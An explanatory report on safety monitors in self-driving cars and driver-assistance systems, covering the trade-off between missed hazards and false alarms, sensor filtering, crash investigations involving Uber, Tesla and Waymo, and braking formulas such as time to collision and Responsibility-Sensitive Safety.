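# Safety monitors for autonomous vehicles and the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms

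## What a safety monitor does and the two ways it can fail

A safety monitor is a system that watches a self-driving vehicle's surroundings and behaviour and can apply the brakes when the driving software is about to cause a crash or fail to avoid one. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) give the usual reasoning in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. Road testing alone cannot feasibly show that driving software built on machine learning is safe enough, so engineers add another component, ideally much simpler and therefore easier to verify, that intervenes when the driving software errs.

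A safety monitor can fail in two ways. A *missed hazard* (a false negative) occurs when it overlooks a real danger or reacts too late, and a *false alarm* (a false positive) occurs when it registers a danger that isn't there. Braking in response to a false alarm is *spurious braking*, which drivers call phantom braking. Making a monitor more sensitive helps it miss fewer people and obstacles but also makes it brake unnecessarily more often.

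Uber faced this problem in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of its self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber did this because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It deliberately risked responding too late to a real hazard in order to avoid reacting to a false one. The board named the distraction of the woman behind the wheel as the probable cause, so the delay does not fully explain the crash.

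### From the sensor to the brakes, and after

Before a car stops for a hazard, it has to sense the hazard, classify it, predict its path, decide to brake and then brake. It also has to decide what to do after braking. Details vary by maker, but Uber's car is a convenient example because the NTSB documented it down to the individual sensors.

That car sensed its surroundings mainly with lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar (which does the same with radio waves) and cameras. It had one lidar on the roof with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. The software combined their output into a set of tracked objects, each with a position, a heading and a speed.

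Uber's software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the label to help predict the object's path. For an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane, it combined the object's earlier positions with the assumption that it would continue along that lane. It assumed no goal for an object labeled "other", treated it as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. A wrong label can therefore prevent the car from braking even when every sensor works.

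The monitor decides whether to brake by comparing an estimate of danger with a *threshold*, the level at which it acts. The estimate often uses *time to collision*, the seconds left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and course. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object 40 metres ahead has two seconds. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues built for their simulated car was simpler than Uber's chain and used no machine learning. It estimated the relative speed of whatever was in front from two consecutive lidar measurements, and braked based on that speed and the car's stopping distance.

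Braking takes time too. Engineers measure its strength by deceleration and its abruptness by *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes. Uber capped automated braking at 7 metres per second squared and jerk at 5 metres per second cubed. At that jerk limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the strongest braking the software allowed.

After an alarm, a driverless vehicle usually tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state, generally a stop, for when it cannot safely continue. Stopping can itself be dangerous, because a car behind may hit the vehicle. The NTSB examined Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018, which list 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, excluding the fatal crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of the 25 followed needless braking, so the figure does not measure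 harm from false alarms. But Terrosi and colleagues say that rear-end collisions after hard braking are frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, and that this risk makes it harder to specify a monitor.

### What is and is not a safety monitor

An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, with no human expected to drive. *Driver assistance* means features that steer, brake or accelerate while a human remains responsible and must supervise. Most of the industry uses the numbered levels of automation from the engineering body SAE International, which makes nearly the same distinction. It calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

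*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB), a factory-fitted function that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision, has no level of driving automation. The 2018 edition of SAE International's definitions explains that AEB intervenes only for a moment, so it does not change the driver's role. The version on Uber's Volvo, sold as City Safety, followed the usual pattern of warning the driver of a coming collision and braking if the driver did nothing.

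A safety monitor is a separate function that can override the *main driving software*, the part of an automated driving system that perceives, plans and normally drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes avoiding crashes in what an automated driving system does. Under that definition, either the main driving software or a separate function could handle emergencies. This report uses "safety monitor" only for the separate function.

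By this standard, Uber's car had no working safety monitor on the night of the crash. Its emergency logic was part of the system that was driving, and the Volvo AEB switched off automatically whenever that system was on. An AEB can serve as a safety monitor if the developer leaves it running, as Uber did after the crash.

A monitor designed to be separate from the main software can still fail at the same time. If both depend on the same camera, glare that blinds the camera disables both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables two supposedly separate systems. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor a lidar that the main software did not use, which they describe as good practice.

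News reports often use "safety monitor" for a person. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, reported that Tesla had begun running driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, with the safety monitors following in chase cars instead of riding inside. Those monitors were employees, as was the woman behind the wheel in Tempe. Here, *human monitor* means a person in this role, whether inside the car or elsewhere.

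### Four outcomes and three rates

A safety monitor can fail to act in time when there is a real danger, or it can act when there is none. Recent robotaxi news includes examples of both errors. In September 2026, Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* described a recall by Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. It also cited a TechCrunch report that sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injury among people who test such cars.

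| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor acts in time | Hit: a child runs out between parked cars and the car stops short | False alarm: the car brakes hard for debris that is not there |
| The monitor does not act, or acts too late | Missed hazard: the car drives on into a flooded street | Correct silence: a pedestrian waits at the kerb and the car passes normally |

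The cases from Engadget illustrate the kinds of error, but they describe the behavior of whole vehicles, so they give little evidence about whether a separate monitor or the main driving software was at fault.

Three ratios follow from the table:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + missed hazards)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

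The *hit rate* is the share of real hazards that the monitor catches in time. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless situations in which it raises an alarm. *Precision* is the share of alarms that concern a real hazard. This is the ratio that passengers notice, because they are aware of the monitor only when an alarm makes the car brake.

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still have very low precision, because real hazards are rare. Suppose a monitor judges a million moments of driving, of which a hundred are dangerous. With a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it produces 95 hits and about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is then about 9 per cent.

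The results of Terrosi and colleagues show something similar, even though their simulated car was so badly trained that real hazards came up constantly. With one version of the main driving software in light traffic, the car on its own crashed once every two kilometres. The monitor prevented 76 per cent of those crashes, or 0.38 per kilometre. Its false-alarm rate was 0.007, which sounds small. But the simulation ran in steps of a tenth of a second, and if each step counts as one chance for an alarm, as the set-up suggests, that makes at least five false alarms per kilometre. (Several alarms in a row might amount to one braking event, so the comparison is rough.)

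Any such count depends on conventions. Terrosi and colleagues allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and scored every earlier alert as false, including one three seconds before a collision that did occur. Correct silences are even harder to count because their number depends on how often the monitor checks the road. In the same uneventful hour, a monitor that checks ten times as often has ten times as many correct silences. It therefore helps to check the denominators before comparing two published false-alarm rates.

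A monitor's hit rate depends on the driving software it is paired with, so a rate measured with one version of the software is a poor guide to the rate with the next. When Terrosi and colleagues paired the same monitor with better-trained driving software, its hit rate in light traffic fell from 76 to 57 per cent. The better software caused fewer dangerous situations, but the monitor missed a larger share of them. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the monitored car crashed slightly more often with the better software than with the worse, 0.174 times per kilometre against 0.154. They present these numbers as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real cars.

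### Why the same reading can support either error

Suppose a lidar gets the same weak return at night from something low at the edge of the lane on a hundred occasions. Five times it was a person, and ninety-five times it was a plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust. Because the input is identical, the monitor has to treat all hundred cases alike. If it brakes, it detects all five people but raises ninety-five false alarms. If it doesn't brake, it avoids the false alarms but misses all five people. A rule that uses only this reading can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

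The threshold determines which readings trigger the brakes. Lowering it catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms, while raising it reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. Developers can choose how to balance the two errors, but they cannot reduce both by adjusting the threshold.

Better sensing can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose a heat-sensitive camera splits the hundred cases into ten warm objects, which include all five people, and ninety cold ones. Braking only for the warm objects catches every person and causes five false alarms. Better classification and path prediction also help, because anything that separates the people from the bags lets the monitor use a threshold that trades off less of one error for the other.

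Waiting is another way to get information, because an object usually becomes clearer as the car gets closer. But a car at 45 miles per hour, the speed of Uber's car as it neared the crash site, travels 20 metres each second. Uber's one-second delay gave the system time to verify the hazard but left less distance to brake.

### The two agencies behind most of the evidence

Most of what the public knows about these errors in the United States comes from two federal bodies with different jobs. The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its strength is detailed investigation. In the Tempe case, it used the car's own data to reconstruct how the software had labelled the pedestrian from one fraction of a second to the next.

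The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects across whole models of vehicle and oversees recalls. This matters particularly for false alarms, because complaints may be the only record of them. Missed hazards tend to cause crashes, which are investigated, while spurious braking more often frightens the driver without causing a crash. NHTSA receives more than 6,000 complaints a month on average, as well as regular reports from manufacturers on injuries, malfunctions and warranty claims, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Its staff rank possible defects by how badly they could hurt someone and how often they occur. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

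A formal investigation normally begins with a *preliminary evaluation*. The investigator requests technical documents and incident records from the manufacturer and analyses whether they indicate an unreasonable risk. NHTSA aims to finish this within eight months. If it needs more testing or data, it moves the case to an *engineering analysis*, which has a target of 18 months. At this stage it can run tests at its own research centre and request information from competing manufacturers.

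The legal test at both stages is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. A car that brakes for no reason on a fast road or fails to detect pedestrians can meet that test. When the evidence is strong enough and the manufacturer has not acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall and, if necessary, order one. Manufacturers ordinarily file a recall before NHTSA makes a formal finding, and the agency then records the recall as "influenced".

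NHTSA closes a case if the evidence falls short, and can revisit it when new information appears. A closed investigation is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. A recall can also happen without a formal investigation. NHTSA handled 966 recalls in 2019 but counted only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often recalled vehicles after informal discussions with the agency.

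## How hazards are lost in sensing and classification

A monitor can brake only for hazards that appear in its input. That input is typically a list of objects that software compiles from sensor data after discarding whatever looks unreliable. Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers, pointed out that a car braking hard for every object it sensed would raise constant false alarms, so the software has to discard a lot. But the filters that remove false alarms can also remove real hazards, such as a parked fire engine or a truck crossing the road.

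### What each sensor measures

A camera records a detailed image, which makes it the best of the three main sensors for recognising what an object is. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it from the object's apparent size, its position in the image or how fast it grows. Shadows can cause false alarms, because the dark edge of a bridge's shadow on the road can resemble the edge of an obstacle. Glare causes misses, because low sun saturates part of the image and hides any car in that part. Darkness, fog or a pale object against a pale sky can leave too little contrast for the software to find an outline.

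Radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio wave, and it measures closing speed directly from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works at night and in most fog, but it measures direction poorly. For example, if a radar can separate two objects only when they are at least 4 degrees apart, then at 100 metres they must be 7 metres apart, or about two traffic lanes. Many car radars also measure height poorly or not at all. A bridge over the road, a steel plate in its surface and a stopped truck can therefore all produce a strong echo straight ahead, closing at exactly the car's own speed. If the car treats all three as obstacles, it will brake at bridges, but if it ignores them all, it will hit the truck. Radar can also miss people, wood and plastic, which reflect radio waves much more weakly than metal does.

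Lidar measures distance precisely by day and night, but only where a laser pulse lands. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the gaps at 100 metres are about 35 centimetres across and 70 centimetres down. A standing adult at that distance returns three or four points, compared with about 55 at 25 metres. Three or four points could equally come from a signpost or a cloud of spray, since lidar also detects exhaust, steam and heavy rain. Software that acts on so few points will sometimes brake for spray, but waiting for more points delays its reaction to real hazards. A chain hung across a driveway is hard to detect even close up, because most pulses pass above or below it.

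### What the filters discard

The crudest filter ignores radar echoes from anything stationary. The software subtracts the car's own speed from the closing speed and discards the object if nothing is left. This removes bridges and steel plates, but also broken-down cars. Some designs keep an object that the radar has already tracked in motion, which helps with a car that brakes to a halt ahead but not with one that was parked before the radar detected it. The filter can even discard moving vehicles, because a radar measures only motion towards or away from itself. A truck crossing at a right angle has almost no such motion, so the radar registers it as stationary.

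Engineers can also require an object to persist over several frames. If noise causes a false detection in one frame out of a hundred and the frames are independent, requiring three in a row cuts that to one in a million. A real object that the sensor detects in 90 per cent of frames passes a given set of three 73 per cent of the time. If the sensor detects it in only half the frames in bad light, that drops to about 12 per cent. The object can still pass in later frames, so the usual drawback is delay. Even with perfect detection at ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time. The delay matters most for hazards that appear suddenly. If each new label restarts the count, the rule can also delay the response to objects that the software keeps relabelling, as Uber's software did with the pedestrian in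 Tempe. The rule does little to prevent false alarms from shadows, because a shadow persists as steadily as a real obstacle.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. Suppose a camera and a radar each catch 90 per cent of hazards and each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless situations, independently. If the car brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but the hit rate falls to 81 per cent, so the car misses nearly twice as many hazards. If either sensor is enough, the hit rate rises to 99 per cent and false alarms nearly double. Real sensors aren't fully independent, since heavy rain can degrade both. An agreement rule also limits the pair to what the worse sensor can detect. In fog, for example, the car won't brake for a hazard the radar detects clearly if the camera can't see it.

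### Crossing trucks at Williston and Delray Beach

According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), Tesla's automatic emergency braking of the mid-2010s activated only when radar and camera agreed. The camera's Mobileye processor classified targets with the help of a large set of images of vehicles from behind. Complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The car hit the semitrailer at 74 miles per hour, killing the car's driver. In the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), investigators calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. The car's automatic emergency braking was on, but its data contained no sign that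 it had registered the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, and the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

Those data don't establish at which stage the system lost the truck. The images investigators recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier event, so they couldn't show what the camera had recorded before the crash. NHTSA explained the miss by the system's design. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in the camera's image set, and engineers had built the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The agency added that the classification algorithms in Tesla's and comparable AEB systems were meant to avoid false braking. This explanation suggests filtering rather than a broken sensor, but it doesn't reconstruct what happened inside the car.

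A crash in Delray Beach, also in Florida, provides slightly more evidence. On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, travelling at 69 miles per hour, hit a semitrailer that was crossing the highway at about 11 miles per hour, and the car's driver died. Again there was no warning and no braking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* relays Tesla's account that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar data never matched. "Not consistently" suggests that the camera detected the truck some of the time, and persistence and agreement rules discard intermittent detections. But a steady detection might not have helped, because Tesla also told the NTSB that the automatic emergency braking wasn't designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high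 speed.

According to the NTSB, Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) at that time was designed to detect slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. With cruise control on, as at Williston, it could also react to something the camera could not classify if the radar also detected it. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed its AEBs to brake for crossing vehicles in any model year up to 2016. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target.

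The industry had known about this gap for years. NHTSA quoted a 2011 report from a project it had sponsored, in which carmakers developed tests for automatic braking. Their systems usually recognised a crossing vehicle very late or not at all. The engineers doubted that automatic braking for crossing vehicles would reach the market soon, partly because it was hard to add without causing more false activations. The industry therefore tolerated missing crossing trucks partly to limit false alarms.

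NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in January 2017 after finding no defect. The NTSB attributed the probable cause of each crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) noted that Autopilot was not designed for roads with cross traffic, but that the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

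### Parked emergency vehicles

The AEB was meant to handle a vehicle standing in the car's own lane, so collisions with emergency vehicles are harder to explain by design limits alone. On 22 January 2018, in Culver City, California, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in the carpool lane when that vehicle moved right, around a fire truck parked diagonally across the lane. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire truck at about 31 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) classed the crash as a rear-end collision, the type that AEB was built for.

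The Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019) says that a warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact and that automatic emergency braking did not engage. At the Tesla's speed, it was then less than 7 metres from the fire truck. The NTSB called stationary objects a "challenging scenario" for such systems, according to Westside Today's *National Transportation Safety Board releases on about 2018 crash*. The fire truck was already stationary when the Tesla arrived, and the vehicle in front had probably hidden it. This is consistent with the weakness of a system that filters out stationary objects, but it doesn't prove that such a filter was responsible.

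NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists 14 crashes involving emergency responders in or beside the road, which caused 15 injuries and one death. According to agency text quoted in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Upgrades Tesla Investigation Into Emergency Vehicle Crashes* (2022), all of them happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that automatic emergency braking had at least slowed the cars in about half the cases.

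If the AEB braked in half of these crashes, it detected the vehicles in those crashes, but too late. The sample can't provide a hit rate because it leaves out every case where the AEB stopped the car in time. NHTSA closed the investigation after Tesla recalled all vehicles with Autopilot for insufficient controls against driver misuse, so the outcome didn't address detection.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

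Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. To compensate for poor visibility, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera images are unreliable and warn the driver. This software can also raise false alarms when the image is clear, or fail to warn the driver when the image deteriorates.

NHTSA suspects that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, too often fails to warn drivers when its cameras are impaired. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed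 to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla also claimed that a new way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the effect of glare. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about the updated version too.

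These concerns are not a finding of defect. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also can't show how often the warning fails, particularly as limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, so outsiders can check little of this. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March, it still had six more recent incidents to analyse, and its usual 18-month target for an engineering analysis would run to September 2027.

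### Waymo's pole, gates and chains

A car can also detect an object and still hit it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix was driving down an alley lined with wooden utility poles to pick up a passenger. According to The Robot Report, the poles stood level with the road rather than behind a kerb. When the car pulled over, it hit one at 8 miles per hour.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, gives four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

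- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while pulling over.
- No other object stood nearby that the car would have avoided anyway.

The Waymo car that hit a utility pole had the pole on its object list, since the perception system could only score objects it had detected. The error was that the software gave the pole too low a damage score. Waymo doesn't define this score in its recall report, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting the object. Such a score would help reduce false alarms by letting a car drive over leaves or a plastic bag without braking. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, but left the recall form's field for the cause blank. *The Waymo utility pole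 crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, guesses that the car could have driven straight down the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when the car pulled over where a pole stood in an area the map treated as safe. The post adds that the recall report doesn't explain how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

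The cause of the collisions with gates and chains is less clear. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports that Waymo cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes collisions with such barriers to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. NHTSA had cited seven collisions and Waymo reported nine more, none with injuries. The last was on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the corrected software. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA had earlier described several of the incidents as collisions with "clearly visible objects".

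Later recalls also involved both failures to recognise hazards and inadequate responses to hazards the cars had detected. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that cars entered freeway construction zones at speed because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

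### What a monitor inherits from the object list

A safety monitor cannot respond to a hazard that is lost before the data reaches it. In the Williston crash, the Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) was the closest thing the car had to a monitor, because it stayed active whether or not Autopilot was on. But it relied on the same camera and radar as Autopilot. When these failed to register the truck, Autopilot maintained the car's speed, no warning sounded and the AEB didn't brake. Similarly, a monitor that relies on the main driving software's filtered object list cannot brake for an object missing from that list, however low its braking threshold.

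A monitor that used the pole's position from the list but ignored its damage score could have braked, while one that also used the score would probably have let the car drive on.

A monitor can avoid inheriting the perception system's omissions by working from raw sensor measurements, as the simulated monitor of Terrosi and colleagues did with its own lidar. On a real road, though, it would have to distinguish spray and steel plates from real obstacles itself, and the filters it used to do this could also discard hazards.

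## How a monitor decides when to brake

Once a monitor has measured an obstacle's position and speed, it has to estimate whether the car will hit it and whether braking can wait. The simplest monitors use a few formulas from school physics, while newer ones learn from recorded driving which situations tend to end in a collision. Both kinds have to predict the next few seconds of traffic, and predictions get less reliable the further ahead they go.

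### Time, braking and distance

Most rule-based triggers use at least one of these quantities:

- time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed
- required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)
- stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Required deceleration is the smallest constant deceleration that would prevent contact if the obstacle kept its present speed. A monitor that uses this measure brakes when the required deceleration approaches the maximum that the brakes and tyres can deliver. The delay in the third formula is the time the computer takes to react plus the time the brakes take to engage.

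Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) towards a fixed obstacle. It starts braking 0.3 seconds after the monitor decides to brake, then decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 6 metres during the delay and 28.6 metres while braking, so it needs 34.6 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, the car would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, so the monitor must decide to brake when the time to collision is 1.7 seconds.

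If the monitor waits one more second, the gap shrinks to 14.6 metres. The braking delay uses up 6 of those, leaving 8.6 metres for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16.7 metres per second, having lost only a sixth of its speed. Stopping within 8.6 metres would take a deceleration of about 23 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road.

This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full strength at once. If jerk is limited to 5 metres per second cubed, as in Uber's car, the same stop takes about 48 metres, and the monitor has to decide 2.4 seconds ahead. A human driver can brake more abruptly. One of the driver models in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) brakes with a jerk of 12.65 metres per second cubed and reaches its full deceleration of 7.59 metres per second squared in 0.6 seconds.

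The right moment to brake also depends on speed. With the brakes from the first example, a car needs 1.0 seconds' notice at 10 metres per second but 2.4 seconds at 30. With a fixed threshold of 1.7 seconds, it would brake earlier than necessary in town and too late on a highway, where it would hit a stationary obstacle at more than 17 metres per second.

Time to collision has another weakness when one car follows another. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) give the example of a car driving at 10 metres per second behind one driving at 9.99. The closing speed is so low that a monitor with a two-second threshold would not act until the cars were 2 centimetres apart. If the car in front then braked suddenly, they would crash. Required deceleration has the same weakness because it also depends on the closing speed.

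### Why an earlier decision causes more false alarms

A monitor could avoid deciding too late by acting at, say, four seconds instead of 1.7. But time to collision is calculated as if everyone will keep their present speed and course, which becomes less accurate the further ahead the monitor predicts. If a cyclist starts to speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second every second, the predicted position is off by half a metre after one second, 2 metres after two, and 4.5 metres after three, which is more than the width of a traffic lane.

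Many situations also look like a coming collision at four seconds and then resolve themselves, such as when a pedestrian walking towards the road stops at the kerb or a slow car ahead turns off. A monitor that brakes at four seconds brakes for all of these. By 1.7 seconds many of them are over, and the car in the example can still stop for the rest. In bad conditions the monitor can't wait as long. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the same car needs 56 metres to stop and has to decide 2.8 seconds ahead, when it is harder to tell whether a pedestrian will stop at the kerb.

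Makers of automatic emergency braking (AEB) have mostly designed it to brake late. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras, AEB systems in 2018 typically activated when the time to collision was one to two seconds. Manufacturers accepted more missed hazards so that false detections would rarely make a car brake unexpectedly. They also had the systems brake only at low speeds, because braking for a false detection is more dangerous at high speed.

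A monitor's assumptions about other drivers matter as much as its timing. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) compares time to collision with a metric called MPrISM, which assumes that other vehicles will behave in the worst possible way. In one scenario, MPrISM raised a false alarm, partly because it assumed that a neighbouring car would steer into the lane. In another, MPrISM correctly raised an alarm while time to collision missed the hazard. In a third, both metrics missed the hazard. These individual cases illustrate how each metric can fail but don't measure how often it does.

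### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes a middle course by assuming the worst *reasonable* behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the rule that a driver shouldn't hit anyone from behind. They ask how large a gap the rear car needs if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. For two cars driving in the same direction, the answer is:

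$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}} \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The symbols (slightly shortened from the original) mean:

- $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
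- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that response time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after responding.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.
- The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, including the distance it covers before it responds. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula gives the same 34.6 metres as in the first example.

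Comparing stopping distances is enough to tell whether the cars will collide. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, and if it is positive at both moments, the cars never touch.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may take its response time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and doesn't reverse. The first derivation contained a small error, which Braun corrected in *Minimum safe distance* (2018), and the formula above includes the correction. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a separate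 proof using a computer theorem prover, again for motion along the lane.

The proof holds for any braking values, but the values determine how cautious the car is. The table gives the safe gap when both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap if the rear car brakes at 7 m/s² | Safe gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² |
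|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 11.4 m | 34.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 16.4 m | 39.1 m |
| No limit | 36.4 m | 59.1 m |

At this speed, a driver who stays one second behind the next car leaves a gap of 20 metres. A monitor using the permissive 11.4 metres would not react to that gap. But if the front car braked at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, a rear car following at 11.4 metres could be 5 metres too close. A monitor using 34.1 metres would leave enough room for the harder braking, but it would brake whenever a car merged 20 metres ahead, which is common in dense traffic. If the monitor assumed no limit on the front car's braking, it would have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

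Whether the braking at 20 metres is a false alarm depends on what counts as danger. The gap is unsafe by the formula, but in nearly all such cases the front car won't brake hard and no collision will follow. RSS also has a safe sideways distance, and the version in *Scenario-based assessment* brakes only when both gaps are shorter than their safe distances. Otherwise a car would brake for every vehicle beside it in the next lane.

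In *Vision Zero*, the same Mobileye team proposed braking earlier but more gently. Their system would start to brake as soon as the gap became unsafe, but would limit jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, so that a false alarm would not jolt the driver or surprise the driver behind. This would make false alarms less harmful, so a manufacturer could accept more of them and miss fewer hazards. The team estimated that the system could prevent about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes, assuming that sensing and other failures would affect fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations. They reported no road test of the system.

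### Monitors that learn to predict collisions

Formulas for distance and speed cover the situations their designers thought of. A learned monitor instead trains on recordings in which each moment is labeled by whether a collision followed within a few seconds. It then gives each new moment a risk score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

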